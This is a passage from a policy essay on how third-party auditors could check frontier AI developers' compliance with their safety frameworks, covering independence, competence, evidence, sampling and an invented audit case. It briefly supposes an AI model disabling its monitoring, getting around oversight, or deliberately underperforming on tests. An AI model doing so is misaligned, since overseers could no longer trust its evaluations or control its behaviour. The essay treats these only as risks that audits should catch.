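In Illinois, the phrase "generally accepted auditing standards and best practices" could fill many of the gaps. An auditor who adopts the Yellow Book must assess all seven threats to independence, and an accountant who conducts an attestation examination must follow the AICPA's independence rules. But in either state, the developer can look for an auditor who prefers a more lenient standard. Governor Newsom asked a group of experts to report in November 2026 on whether California should require embedded evaluators and define what counts as an adequate audit.

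Both states let developers choose their own auditors. A developer could therefore follow every rule in the table and still replace an auditor it found too strict.

### An experiment in Gujarat

The best evidence on that problem comes from pollution audits in India. The state of Gujarat required many industrial plants to choose and pay private auditors, who measured the plants' pollution and reported to the regulator. In *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms*, Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan (2013) tested a different arrangement over two years. They randomly assigned 233 of 473 plants to it, while the others kept the old one.

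Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random, and the auditors received a fixed fee from a central pool, set high enough to cover the cost of a proper audit. Independent technical staff visited some plants soon after the auditors and repeated their measurements, which is called back-checking. In the second year, the auditors' pay also depended partly on their accuracy.

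Under the old system, auditors reported that about 7 percent of plants exceeded the limit for particulates (fine particles from chimneys), when the true figure was about 59 percent. Many of the false readings fell just below the legal limit. Auditors under the new system were about 80 percent less likely to falsely report a reading as within the limit. Some auditors worked under both systems and reported more truthfully under the new one, which suggests that incentives mattered more than individual honesty.

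Plants under the new system also cut their emissions by about 0.21 standard deviations on average, a modest effect, with the largest reductions at the dirtiest plants. Because the researchers introduced the changes together, the experiment can't show how much each contributed.

Central payment would be the easiest arrangement to apply to AI, because there are only a handful of large developers and all of them can afford to contribute to a fund. Caroline Siegel-Singh of the Federation of American Scientists has proposed that companies and governments pool the money, and Anthropic supports the general idea. Someone independent would have to manage the fund, or the largest contributor might have as much influence over the auditor as a paying client has.

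Random assignment is harder with so few organisations. Suppose there are five developers and six capable auditors. After excluding auditors that resell a developer's products or employ its former staff, each developer might have only one or two left, and the draw would hardly be random. An auditor would also expect to deal with the same developers again, often as a consultant or a researcher asking for access. In Gujarat, by contrast, an auditor who displeased one plant owner had hundreds of other plants to work for. Even so, a draw between two auditors would prevent the developer from choosing the more lenient one.

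Back-checks would work well for facts. A second team could compare the logs with the release date, or rerun the biology test on a stored copy of the same model. Back-checks would work much less well for judging whether the test was any good, because no instrument gives the correct answer. If the fund rewarded auditors for agreeing with the second team, it might only encourage them to give the conventional opinion.

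The effect on pollution may be the hardest to reproduce. Gujarat's regulator received the auditors' readings and could punish plants that exceeded a numerical limit. The Illinois Attorney General receives a report that the developer has redacted, and most frameworks contain few limits that clear.

### Would competing verifiers be too lenient?

The FRONTIER Act would let the largest developers choose among licensed independent verification organizations. Keller Scholl, in *Don't let independent AI audits provide a false sense of safety*, compares such a market to the credit-rating agencies before the 2008 financial crisis. Banks paid the agencies to rate packages of loans. If an agency's employee thought a package didn't deserve the top rating, the bank could go to a competitor. Refusing to give the top rating would have cost an agency business immediately, while any penalty for a bad rating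 was years away and too small to threaten its survival.

Scholl expects verifiers to do the minimum the government requires and to compete on speed and cost. He thinks customers may not object. Someone buying a building wants a strict fire code because she doesn't want her property to burn down, but a business buying an AI product bears only a small part of the harm from a catastrophe. It might even prefer a developer that spends less on verification and more on features.

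Fathom, the policy nonprofit that developed the licensing model and helped draft the FRONTIER Act, accepts part of this. Its chief executive, Andrew Freedman, told CNBC that without government oversight, evaluators could become beholden to the large developers and "start rubber-stamping stuff". Fathom's answer is a licence to operate, which a verifier can lose if it fails to achieve the outcomes the government sets. Scholl replies that the rating agencies had government certification too.

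The disagreement depends on whether a verifier would expect to lose its licence. Catastrophes are rare, so a careless verifier could approve dangerous models for years before anything went wrong. If there were only three verifiers, the government might also hesitate to close one. Scholl points to accountancy, where governments have avoided destroying large firms for fear of leaving too few. The threat would be more believable if an inspector regularly examined the verifiers' work and could revoke a licence for a bad assessment, even if the model had caused no harm.

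Scholl also considers random assignment, but says it would remove the competition that is supposed to make verifiers improve their methods. The Gujarat experiment partly answers his objection. Its auditors couldn't win work by pleasing a plant, but in the second year they could earn more by being accurate. A fund for AI audits could use similar incentives for the parts of an assessment that a second team can check. His objection still holds for judgements about adequacy, whose accuracy nobody can yet measure.

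## Who is qualified to do the audit?

An independent auditor can still approve a worthless biology test if she doesn't understand it. The Illinois Act addresses this risk in half a sentence. The Korea Times' *Illinois ordered an audit of AI developers. Who will do it?* (2026), a column first published in the Chicago Tribune, argues that the statute "describes a profession that does not exist". No board admits these auditors or disciplines the bad ones. Accounting firms know how to check a company against stated controls, but their methods don't yet cover model safety. Specialist evaluators understand the models and test them, but don't usually attest to compliance.

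James and Chase Malackowski, who wrote the column, co-founded a company that sells AI assurance, so they have a commercial interest in the new profession. The Act forbids auditors to have financial interests in developers, but an evaluator that has only done research with a developer could still qualify. The Malackowskis overstate this obstacle when they claim that the Act forbids research relationships.

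The column compares AI auditing to the securities laws of 1933 and 1934, which it credits with creating a profession to audit companies. But New York had begun licensing public accountants in 1896, so Congress could rely on people who already had licences and a method. Illinois has required audits before such a profession exists for AI, with no guarantee that auditors will be available by 2028.

### How auditors define competence

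American accountants prove their competence mainly with a licence. To get one, a candidate normally has to complete a degree that includes accounting courses, pass the national CPA examination and work under supervision for a period. The examination covers auditing, financial reporting, tax and one elective. The elective on information systems and controls would help an auditor review who has access to a developer's model weights, but no part of the examination covers how to find out what a model can do.

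Under PCAOB's *AT Section 101 Attest Engagements*, the older text of the attestation standards, even a licensed accountant must be competent in attestation and have adequate knowledge of the subject. She can acquire that knowledge through courses, practical experience or even self-study. She can also rely on specialists for some of it, but she must know enough to explain the work's purpose to them and judge whether they achieved it.

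GAO's Yellow Book judges the competence of the team as a whole but expects more of its senior members. Junior auditors need basic proficiency because their tasks, such as comparing test dates with release dates, involve little ambiguity. Partners and directors, who may sign the report, need advanced proficiency because they handle the hardest judgements, such as whether a developer has broken a vaguely worded promise. GAO doesn't necessarily measure competence by years of auditing, which helps evaluators who are new to it, but every auditor must know the Yellow Book.

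Auditors must also keep learning. GAO's *Continuing Professional Education* requires at least 80 hours of training every two years, with at least 20 in each year. Of the 80 hours, 24 must concern government, government auditing or the audited organisation's particular environment. Courses on the scientific subject of an audit can count towards the 24, so an auditor could use those hours to study tests for biological-weapons uplift.

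Some of the counting rules would seem odd to an AI researcher. A month spent running model evaluations earns no hours, because on-the-job training doesn't count. The researcher could earn up to 40 hours by teaching or lecturing and another 20 by publishing, if the work improved her skill as an auditor. Eighty hours over two years is about one working week a year, which may keep an expert up to date but won't make an accountant an expert in biosecurity.

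### The rules on using specialists

Auditors have long relied on people from other professions. O'Reilly's *AU-C 620 Using the Work of an Auditor's Specialist*, a guide to the relevant section of GAAS, gives examples such as an actuary who calculates retirement benefits and a petroleum engineer who estimates oil reserves. The rules for audits of listed companies are the most detailed, and a safety auditor could borrow them though they don't formally apply to her.

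PCAOB's *AS 1210* covers outside specialists hired by the auditor. The auditor first looks at the specialist's credentials, experience and reputation, and may not use someone who lacks the necessary skill. She also asks about the specialist's ties to the company, including jobs, investments and family relationships. The two then agree and record who will test the company's data, who will evaluate its assumptions and who will evaluate its methods. The auditor compares the specialist's findings with her other evidence. If they conflict, or if the specialist had no reasonable basis for an important assumption, more work is needed.

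When a specialist has ties to the company, the auditor can check the specialist's work more thoroughly or hire someone else. The auditor of an AI developer may have no one else to hire, because few people can evaluate the newest models and many of them have worked for the companies that build them.

The company has specialists too, and the auditor must treat their work with more caution. PCAOB's *Considerations for Audit Firms Using the Work of Specialists* (2025), a paper by the regulator's inspection staff, describes an engineer who estimates an oil company's reserves. Much of his pay depends on the company's earnings, and he reports to the chief financial officer. The auditor therefore needs more persuasive evidence than if the engineer were independent. A developer's own evaluation team could be in a similar position if its members own company shares and report to an executive who wants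 to release the model.

The auditor tests the company's data, considers whether the important assumptions are reasonable and decides whether the method suits the purpose. She doesn't have to repeat the engineer's work. The same three steps would be a good start for auditing a test of whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon. The data are the questions and the model's recorded answers. One assumption might be that the questions cover the steps at which most would-be weapon makers fail. The method includes how hard the testers tried to get the model's best performance.

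The auditor remains responsible for the opinion, whatever help she uses. AUASB's *The Auditor’s Responsibility for the Conclusion*, part of the Australian auditing standards, states that she has sole responsibility and that using an expert's work supplied by the company doesn't reduce it.

### Can an accountant sign for a test she can't run?

Suppose a manufacturer has assets of $900 million and owes its staff pensions worth $60 million. The auditor can't do the actuary's calculation, but she can check the staff records, compare the assumed interest rate with bond yields and ask why the pension figure has changed since last year. If the actuary is still wrong by 20 percent, the error is $12 million. That may be material, but most of the auditor's evidence about the company's other assets and debts is still good.

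At an AI developer, specialists might do most of the important work. One group would examine the model evaluations, another the biology, and a third the security of the weights. The accountant would be left with the approvals, dates and interviews. If the specialists were wrong about the model's capabilities, her records could be perfect even though the model should never have been released. She would also have few outside figures to compare with their conclusions. In a financial audit, she can check a specialist's assumptions against market data such as bond yields, but no market provides the probability that a novice can grow a pathogen.

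PCAOB staff acknowledge a milder form of this problem in financial audits, where a specialist's work is often "not entirely transparent to the auditor". The auditor may lack both full access to the work and the knowledge to understand all of it.

An auditor doesn't need to be able to run a biology test to sign a report that mentions one. To report that the developer ran the promised test before release, she has to identify the right model version and trace the test records. With some training, she could also ask whether the testers had switched off the model's refusals, how many attempts they allowed and who graded the answers. But she can't responsibly sign a conclusion that the test would reveal a dangerous model if she can't evaluate the specialist's reasoning. If two biologists disagreed about whether the test left out the hardest laboratory steps, she would have to choose between them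 by reputation.

An evaluator without audit training may instead fail to verify what the developer gives her. Say a developer gives her a list of the twelve models it released during the year, and she finds that it tested all twelve properly. An experienced auditor would start from billing records or server logs to see which models customers had actually used, and might find a thirteenth that nobody tested. Auditors call this a test of completeness. Even an excellent set of biology questions wouldn't reveal the missing model. An evaluator could also accept a copy of a model from the developer without confirming that it was the version on sale.

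These skills are probably easier to learn than virology, but the evaluator has to learn them before signing an audit report. Under the AICPA's attestation standards, she would also need an accountant's licence.

### Three ways to build the team

Read literally, the Illinois Act requires an auditor to have past experience with model-safety experts, but it doesn't require those experts to work on the audit in question. A large firm could have a model-safety group in London and send only accountants to the developer. The Act's broader requirement of "demonstrated competence to perform the audit" should prevent this, but the Illinois General Assembly didn't specify how to demonstrate that competence. The audit report must list the people involved, but not their qualifications.

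**An accounting firm with specialists** would satisfy the literal test if it had already employed or contracted frontier-safety experts. A firm that first contracted one the week before the audit would have hardly any experience. The firm's strength is its established method for examining controls, keeping records and supervising a large team. The danger is that the partner could overrule the specialists without understanding their advice. To prevent that, the firm could make a model-evaluation expert a senior member of the team, with the right to have any disagreement recorded in the public report.

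**An evaluator that learns audit method** easily meets the requirement for experts if it has employed or hired some. A researcher who works alone might fail it because she has never hired another expert, even though she is one herself. The harder requirement is competence to perform the whole audit. The Act requires a detailed assessment of internal controls but, as DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026) notes, doesn't define the term. Accountants have decades of practice to draw on, whereas an evaluator would have to learn what counts as a control and how to test whether it worked all year.

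GAO's *Government Auditing Standards* (2024) set a December 2025 deadline for putting the required quality-management system in place, so the evaluator would get no transition period if it chose a Yellow Book performance audit. A voluntary audit in 2027 would give it time to find mistakes and evidence of competence to show when asked.

**A joint team** of accountants and evaluators has the best mix of skills, but the Act refers to one third party and one lead auditor. The simplest solution is for one organisation to accept the appointment and hire the other. The lead organisation must then satisfy the competence test itself, and a history of working with its partner would help. The two should also write down who checks what, because otherwise each might assume that the other had confirmed the model version.

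An accounting firm and an evaluator could divide the conclusions as well as the work. The firm could give its opinion on compliance, and the evaluator could publish a separate report on the quality of the tests. The older attestation text allows an attestation engagement to form part of a larger one, with the attestation standards applying only to that part. The PCAOB requires that readers be able to tell the two kinds of report apart. Even with separate reports, the accountant would still have to assess any of the evaluator's findings that her opinion relied on.

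A joint team led by an accounting firm is probably the safest choice for the first Illinois audits, since most of the work concerns compliance and controls. The case for putting an evaluator in charge is stronger when the main question is whether the safeguards are adequate, and the sustainability standard ISSA 5000 offers a precedent for doing so.

### Certificates in AI auditing

Several organisations have begun to offer qualifications in AI auditing, but none of the main schemes tests knowledge of frontier-model safety. ISACA, an association of information-systems auditors, introduced its Advanced in AI Audit certificate in 2025. Candidates must already hold a recognised audit qualification. The examination covers AI governance and risks, how organisations operate AI systems, and the tools for auditing them. Someone who passed should be able to question a developer's approval process intelligently,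 but the certificate wouldn't show that they could judge how demanding a model's biology test was.

The International Association of Algorithmic Auditors promotes standards and good practice in algorithm auditing. Much of that field developed around systems that sort job applicants or decide who gets a loan, where the usual concern is unfair treatment. Membership could show interest in the work and familiarity with such audits, but it isn't a professional licence.

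ISO/IEC 42006 requires certification bodies to make sure that their auditors understand AI and the management-system standard they audit against. That knowledge would be very useful for checking who is responsible for a risk or whether the company reviews it regularly, but it wouldn't help much with deciding whether a model had deliberately done badly on a test.

Without a suitable certificate, an auditor choosing a specialist has to rely on weaker evidence. GAO allows for this and lists the specialist's reputation among peers, previous work and knowledge of the field's standards. A published review in which the specialist found a real flaw would be good evidence. An examination could test the same ability by asking candidates to find several mistakes planted in an evaluation report.

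### How many auditors would Illinois need?

The state should soon know how many companies the law covers. From January 1, 2027, a large frontier developer must file a disclosure statement with the Illinois emergency management agency before it develops, deploys or operates a frontier model in the state. For a rough estimate, we can assume eight developers.

Apollo Research's assessment at OpenAI took six people four months, which gives some idea of how many specialists an audit requires. The estimate below assumes a team of that size for all the model evaluations at each developer. The other figures are guesses for a thorough audit that examines the quality of the tests as well as compliance. The estimate also assumes that each person is available for audits eight months a year and spends the rest on research, training and leave.

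| Work | People per developer | Months each | People needed for eight developers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model evaluation | 6 | 4 | 24 |
| Biosecurity | 2 | 4 | 8 |
| Information security | 4 | 3 | 12 |
| Controls, records and interviews | 6 | 6 | 36 |
| Total | 18 | | 80 |

Eighty people is a small number by accountancy standards, and any of the largest firms could easily find the 36 needed to examine controls and records. The 24 model evaluators would be harder to find, because they amount to four teams the size of Apollo's at OpenAI. Conflicts of interest would rule out some candidates, and the audit would leave the others less time to test new models for dangerous capabilities, which is arguably more urgent.

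An audit that only checks compliance would need far fewer specialists. If two evaluators spent two months at each developer helping the auditors understand the test records, four people could cover all eight companies in a year. The shortage of specialists therefore mostly affects audits that try to judge whether the tests are any good.

If all eight developers wanted the thorough audit in the same months, they would need 144 people at once, including 48 model evaluators. Auditors of company accounts face a similar rush because many companies end their financial year in December. But the Illinois Act sets no deadline for finishing the audit, so developers could spread their audits over the year and share specialists.

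## What evidence would show that a safety process was followed?

Even a well-qualified audit team can report only what its evidence supports. Suppose a developer promises to test every major model before its staff start using it, and to have a named officer approve each one. To check whether the developer kept that promise, an auditor could ask the officer, read the signed approvals, or compare the approvals with server records of when staff first used each model. These sources may conflict, and auditing standards contain rules for deciding how far to trust each one.

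### Kinds of evidence

The PCAOB's *AS 1105*, the evidence standard for audits of listed companies, describes several ways of gathering evidence. The table applies five of them to the developer's promise, ordered roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Method | What the auditor might do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Inquiry | Ask the head of evaluations whether testing always came first | He may misremember, or want to protect his team |
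| Observation | Watch the team test the next model | She learns about one day, and people may take more care when someone is watching |
| Inspection | Read the test records, approvals and server logs | Somebody may have written or changed a record later |
| Outside confirmation | Ask the cloud provider to write to her directly with the dates of the test jobs | The provider may not know what the jobs were for |
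| Reperformance | Repeat the check that the tested model and the one in use are identical | Repeating the longer tests is expensive |

The order isn't fixed. The PCAOB generally considers evidence more reliable when it comes from a knowledgeable source outside the company, when the auditor obtains it directly, and when it is an original rather than a copy. It also considers a company's records more reliable when the company has good controls over them. A log that any engineer can edit might be less reliable than a statement from someone with nothing to gain.

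Under PCAOB standards, inquiry (asking people questions) can never by itself support a conclusion that a control works. Asking twelve managers instead of one doesn't help much, because more evidence of the same kind doesn't make up for its poor quality. GAO's *Requirements* on evidence treats testimony as more reliable when the witness has direct knowledge, isn't biased and can speak freely, so an engineer's answers are less reliable if her manager is in the room.

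Outside confirmation is much harder to get at an AI developer than in a financial audit, where a bank can confirm the company's balance. Hardly anyone outside the developer knows when its staff started using an unreleased model. The developer's cloud provider has some information about this, but some cloud providers own shares in the developers they serve.

A safety auditor therefore has to rely more on inspection and reperformance. *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* (Gomez, Buick and colleagues, 2025) suggests comparing the cryptographic fingerprints of the tested model and the model in use. A fingerprint is a short code that a computer calculates from a file. If anyone had changed even one of the model's weights after the test, the two codes would almost certainly differ. The auditor should calculate both codes herself, or watch someone do it, instead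 of accepting a list from the company.

### How much evidence is enough

Auditors plan the amount of work with a simple formula:

audit risk = inherent risk × control risk × detection risk

Audit risk is the chance that the auditor gives a favourable opinion despite a material deviation. Inherent risk is the chance that such a deviation would occur if the company had no controls. Control risk is the chance that the controls would fail to prevent or correct it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor's tests would then miss it.

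The auditor can change only the detection risk. Suppose she will accept an audit risk of 5 percent. Engineers are eager to use each new model, so she puts the inherent risk at 80 percent. The controls look fairly good, so she puts the control risk at 25 percent. Her detection risk can then be as high as 0.05 ÷ (0.8 × 0.25), or 25 percent. If she learns that engineers can easily get around the controls, she raises the control risk to 100 percent, and the detection risk has to fall to about 6 percent. She will then need to examine more items, get stronger evidence or both.

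These percentages are judgements, and many auditors use "high", "moderate" and "low" instead. A financial auditor can at least draw on decades of experience of how often companies make certain errors. Nobody has a comparable record for AI developers, so in the first year a cautious auditor would assume that the controls don't work until she had tested them.

Audit risk, the chance that the auditor's opinion about compliance is wrong, is also easy to confuse with the risk from the model. An audit risk of 5 percent does not mean a 5 percent chance of catastrophe.

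### An invented audit

Larkfield is an invented AI developer. An accounting firm with model evaluators on its team is examining Larkfield's conduct during 2028. The firm is following the Yellow Book, so its report will contain both an opinion and findings.

The criteria come from two promises in Larkfield's safety framework. First, before employees outside the evaluation team can use a major model, the company will finish its biology and cyber tests on that version, and the Chief Safety Officer will approve its use in writing. Second, monitoring staff will review each day's alerts about internal use by the end of the next day. Promises like these would be natural in Illinois, where the General Assembly requires frameworks to cover the risks of internal use, including the risk that a model gets around oversight.

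The framework defines a major model as any newly trained model, or any existing model that has had more than a week of further training. Without that definition, Larkfield could avoid the tests by calling a model minor.

The auditor next lists what could go wrong and which control should prevent it:

- Staff might use a model too early, so the company's chat tool hides each new model until someone enters an approval number.
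- The team might test one version while staff use another, so the approval form includes the fingerprint of the tested version.
- The officer might sign without reading the results, so she has to write a reason for each decision.
- Somebody might leave a model out of the process, so at the end of each month the security team compares the models running on the servers with the list of approvals.

The auditor then asks whether each control would work if everyone used it properly (its design) and whether people used it properly all year (its operation). She can usually check the design by following one model from the end of its training to its first use by staff. Checking the operation takes more evidence because, as the Frontier Model Forum acknowledges, documents describe what the company intended. Gomez and colleagues cite the credit-reporting company Equifax, which had risk registers and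 incident-handling procedures before its 2017 data breach but had not patched a known weakness.

At Larkfield, the head of infrastructure tells the auditor that staff can access models only through the chat tool. If he is right, the design looks adequate.

### Six approvals

Larkfield approved six major models in 2028, and the auditor examines all of them. The PCAOB suggests examining every item when there are only a few large ones. Sampling would be a poor choice here because, if only one model had a problem, a random sample of three would have an even chance of missing it.

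Before she relies on the count of six models, she has her team search the servers for others. The team finds none, then extracts the time when an employee outside the evaluation team first used each model.

| Model | Tests finished | Officer approved | First use by other staff |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | February 10 | February 11 | February 14 |
| B | April 3 | April 4 | April 4 |
| C | June 19 | June 20 | June 23 |
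| D | September 8 | September 8 | September 5 |
| E | October 16 | October 18 | October 19 |
| F | December 1 | December 4 | December 5 |

For Model B, she needs the time of day as well as the date, and finds that the approval came four hours before the first use. Model D would have passed on the approval forms alone, because the officer signed after the tests had finished, but the server logs contain requests from three days earlier.

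When two sources conflict, the PCAOB requires the auditor to do whatever further work is needed to resolve the matter. She checks that the server's clock was right and that the users weren't evaluators. She then interviews some of them and learns that they reached the model through an internal coding tool that the head of infrastructure had forgotten. In all, 140 engineers had used it.

### Sampling 366 daily reviews

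Larkfield's monitoring staff should have completed 366 daily reviews in 2028, a leap year. Rereading every alert would take months, so the auditor draws a random sample of days. GAO considers statistical sampling generally stronger than other methods when the auditor needs a representative sample.

She first decides what rate of deviation she could tolerate. Call it *p*. If the true rate is *p*, the chance that one randomly chosen day has no deviation is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* days all have none is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. She wants a clean sample to be unlikely if the true rate is as high as *p*, so she sets that chance at 5 percent:

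(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln(0.05), and therefore

*n* = ln(0.05) / ln(1 − *p*)

For a tolerable rate of 5 percent, this is −2.996 ÷ −0.0513, or 58.4, which she rounds up to 59. If all 59 days are in order, she can be 95 percent confident that Larkfield failed to do the review properly on fewer than 5 percent of days. The formula assumes a very large population, so a slightly smaller sample would be enough for 366 days.

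If she finds even one bad day among the 59, she can't draw that conclusion, because the true rate could be nearly 8 percent. To allow for one bad day, she would have had to plan a sample of 93. A stricter tolerance also requires a larger sample. At 1 percent the formula gives 299 days, so she might as well read all 366.

A tolerance of 5 percent allows up to 18 missed days a year, which may seem a lot for a process meant to prevent catastrophes. A random sample gives good evidence of how staff usually behave but poor evidence of what happened on the worst day of the year. If a model tried to disable its monitoring on only one day, a random sample of 59 days would have an 84 percent chance of missing that day.

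The auditor can partly make up for this by deliberately adding days to the sample, such as public holidays, the days with the most alerts and the week after each new model arrived. The PCAOB allows this but forbids projecting the results from those days to the rest of the year. She can also write a short program to check that someone signed off all 366 reviews. The program can't show whether the reviewer understood the alerts, so she still has to read the sample.

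At Larkfield, the auditor finds no problems on any of the sampled days. The auditor also reads the alerts for September 5 to 8, when engineers were using Model D too early, and finds nothing serious.

### The finding and the opinion

The auditor writes up the early use of Model D as a four-part finding:

- Criteria: Larkfield promised to finish its tests and obtain the Chief Safety Officer's approval before other employees could use a major model.
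- Condition: From September 5 to 8, 2028, 140 engineers used Model D before the company had finished testing it and before the officer had approved it.
- Cause: The company connected its coding tool to the model servers in July without adding the lock that it used in the chat tool. Nobody was responsible for checking new tools. The monthly comparison of models and approvals couldn't reveal the gap, because the officer had approved Model D before the end of September.
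- Effect: For three days the company did not know whether a model that could read its source code was also capable of a serious cyberattack. The finished tests put the model below the company's threshold.

She recommends moving the lock from the individual tools to the servers. She also asks Larkfield for the managers' response and the name of the person who has to fix the problem, which the example finding in Gomez and colleagues' paper includes.

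Larkfield's managers argue that the deviation is immaterial because Model D turned out to be harmless. The auditor disagrees. The point of the promise was to find that out before staff used the model, and a reader deciding whether to trust the company would want to know that it hadn't. But the deviation affected one model, for three days, inside the company, and the monitoring staff had reviewed the alerts on time. She considers it material but confined, and gives a qualified opinion:

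"In our opinion, Larkfield complied, in all material respects, with the two commitments during 2028, except that 140 employees used Model D before the company had finished testing and approved it."

Slightly different facts could have changed her opinion. If Model D had tested above the threshold, she would have had a good argument for an adverse opinion. If Larkfield had deleted the server logs, she could not have established when staff first used any of the models, and might have had to disclaim an opinion on the first promise.

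### When the auditor can't take notes

Server logs and test results are among a developer's most sensitive records, and Illinois lets developers restrict note-taking and copying. But auditing standards require auditors to keep records of their work. Under GAO's *Audit Documentation*, those records must let an experienced auditor with no connection to the audit understand what the original auditors did, what evidence they obtained, where it came from and what they concluded. The original auditors must also have the records that support their findings before they issue the report.

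The conflict is limited because GAO doesn't require copies of the documents she examined, only a file number or some other way of identifying each one. For Model D, she could note the log file's name and fingerprint, the search she ran, the date she ran it and the time of the first request. An outsider could later repeat the search on the original. A ban on copying therefore does little harm if the company keeps the originals, but she couldn't make these records if the company banned all notes.

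The Illinois General Assembly seems to have expected auditors to keep records, because a later section of the Act exempts their "work papers" and notes from public disclosure if the state obtains them. An auditor's right to the materials she needs supports the same reading, since her duties include following generally accepted auditing standards. A developer could reply that the Act expressly permits restrictions on note-taking. To respect both provisions, the Act should be read to let the developer control how and where the auditor takes notes, but not to let it prevent her from keeping an adequate record.

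A restriction becomes a scope limitation when it keeps her from getting the evidence for a conclusion, or from recording enough to support it.

| Restriction | Is it a scope limitation? |
|---|---|
| She reads the logs in a secure room and takes notes, but may not copy them | No, if her notes identify each log and the company keeps the originals |
| The company removes technical secrets from the notes she takes away | No, if the complete notes stay on site and later reviewers can read them |
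| She may read the test results but may not write down dates or version numbers | Yes, for any conclusion about the order of events or the version tested |
| She may not take any notes | Yes, for every conclusion that depends on those materials |

A restriction on access limits the auditor's evidence just as much when the law permits it. GAO's rule covers departures from its standards caused by laws or by limits on access, and in either case the auditor must document the effect on her conclusions. She may then have to qualify or disclaim her opinion.

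Gomez and colleagues describe a secure room that would meet most of a developer's concerns. The auditor works on a computer with no outside network, no working clipboard and no way to attach a drive, and the system records everything she does. For the most sensitive material, she has to work in person in a guarded room at the company's headquarters. Lawyers in merger cases and people who handle classified documents already work under similar arrangements.

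The auditor could keep her working papers in the same room, with two additions that the paper doesn't discuss. If the developer alone held the papers, its staff could change them, or read them to see what she planned to test next. She should encrypt them with a key that only her firm holds, and take away a fingerprint of each file so that she can detect any later change. Managers could also use the system's record of her activity to follow her inquiries, so that record should go to a security officer who doesn't work for the people under audit.

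The contract should also guarantee access for later reviewers, because GAO requires auditors to make their records available to other auditors and reviewers, subject to the law. Section 10 of the Illinois Act requires the developer to keep the unredacted report while a model is deployed and for five years afterward, but has no matching rule for working papers. The parties could agree to keep those papers for the same period.

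### Relying on internal auditors

A developer could also have its own auditors, who would work inside its security perimeter all year. Internal auditors are usually employees, but they report to the board instead of to the managers whose work they examine. Large listed companies and banks commonly have them. According to Gomez and colleagues, AI developers have mostly used only outside tests of particular models and ordinary security certificates, and there is little evidence that anyone checks whether the developers follow their safety frameworks.

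Gomez and colleagues divide the possible audit work into three levels. At the model level, auditors examine dangerous-capability tests and filters. At the system level, they examine access controls, monitoring and incident response. At the governance level, they examine who makes decisions and on what information. Larkfield's problem with Model D was at the system level. An audit confined to governance might have missed it, because the right officer had signed the required form.

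Gomez and colleagues favour a permanent head of internal audit who brings in outside specialists when the company needs them. That person could keep the most sensitive files inside the company and show the specialists only what each task requires. In the paper's sample plan, the auditors spend 100 working days on tests of cyber capabilities, 100 on filters and 80 on incident response. The design draws on banking and other industries, and Gomez and colleagues did not try it out at an AI developer.

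An outside auditor can save time by using the internal auditors' work, but she has to test it first. GAO requires her to find out what the company's staff or other auditors did to make sure their information was reliable. Suppose Larkfield's internal auditors had compared the server logs with the approvals every month. She could repeat the comparison for two months she chose and, if her results matched theirs, do less work on the other ten. She should still check all six approvals herself, because there are so few and a mistake in any one could change her opinion.

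She also has to consider whether the internal auditors are objective, especially if they own shares in the company or used to work on its safety team. Gomez and colleagues recommend a cooling-off period for former safety staff and acknowledge that outsiders may still see the work as "marking one's own homework". In Illinois, the internal auditors' work can't replace the required audit, which only a third party may perform.

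An auditor can rely too heavily on answers from inside the company. Gomez and colleagues use METR's review of Anthropic's 2025 report on the risk of sabotage by its models as an example of how outsiders can work without seeing the most sensitive evidence. METR worked mainly from Anthropic's responses to a detailed list of assumptions and did not inspect most of the underlying material. METR was reviewing an argument and didn't claim that its review was an audit. But under the PCAOB's rules, even detailed answers from company staff are only inquiry, so an Illinois auditor who had nothing else could not conclude that a control had worked.

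### What period does the audit cover?

Like a SOC 2 report, a safety audit can cover either a single date or a period. Suppose Larkfield fixed the lock in November. A report on its controls as of December 31 could be entirely favourable and omit the three days in September. Only a report on all of 2028 would have to include them. The Illinois Act does not specify what period the yearly audit must cover, but the duty to comply with the framework is continuous, so a report on the full year fits that duty much better.

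The auditor must then make sure that a full year of evidence exists. Many companies delete server logs after a few months to save money or protect privacy. If Larkfield deleted its logs after 90 days and the auditor arrived on January 8, 2029, she could check when staff first used Models E and F, but the evidence about the other four models would be gone. In the sample finding by Gomez and colleagues, a company similarly deletes records of conversations before anyone can investigate an incident. A developer preparing for Illinois should start keeping the relevant logs by January 1, 2028, and the auditor should visit several times during the year.

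Even a good yearly report arrives late. If the auditor finished the Larkfield report at the end of April 2029 and the company took all 30 days it is allowed before publishing, the public would learn about Model D almost nine months after the event. Larkfield introduces a model about every two months, so it would probably have replaced Model F at least twice by then. Gomez and colleagues cite a 2024 estimate that developers release a major model roughly every 110 days, which would also make most yearly reports out of date by the time they were published.

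The dangers can change just as quickly. The same paper recounts that in August 2025, Anthropic described cyberattacks in which people using its model still closely directed the work. By November, it had disclosed a state-sponsored campaign in which AI did most of the work. An auditor who planned tests in the summer could have been checking the wrong safeguards by autumn.

Gomez and colleagues recommend different schedules for different parts of the process. A yearly audit is usually enough for governance, which changes slowly. Conclusions about models go out of date fastest, and auditors might return every three or six months after a serious incident or an unexpected jump in a model's abilities. They could also do a rapid review in six to eight weeks, though it would give only limited assurance. More frequent audits would take time from the safety staff who test the models.

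The Illinois Act already sets a faster schedule for reporting on risk from internal use. Developers must send the state a summary of their assessments of this risk every three months, or on another reasonable schedule. An auditor could time her visits to match and compare each summary with the monitoring records while the people who wrote the summary still remember the details.

A computer can check simple facts continuously. A program that compared every request to Larkfield's servers with the list of approvals could have raised an alarm within minutes on September 5. Gomez and colleagues consider this kind of continuous auditing most useful for system-level controls, but warn that someone also has to check the program. If the auditor wrote it, she would later be judging her own work. It would be better for Larkfield to build the program and for her to test it. For example, she could have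 staff connect a harmless dummy model without approval and see whether the alarm goes off.

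## Can the rules of evidence handle tests of AI models?

Larkfield's auditor could establish when the company tested Model D and which version it tested. It is much harder to establish that the model really was below the threshold for serious cyberattacks. For her to rely on the score, it would have to be appropriate evidence, which under PCAOB standards means relevant and reliable. A low score is relevant if it bears on whether the model could carry out such an attack, and reliable if it is accurate. Brundage and colleagues want auditors to protect construct validity, which means that a test measures the ability it is supposed to measure, and ecological validity, which means that its conditions resemble real use.

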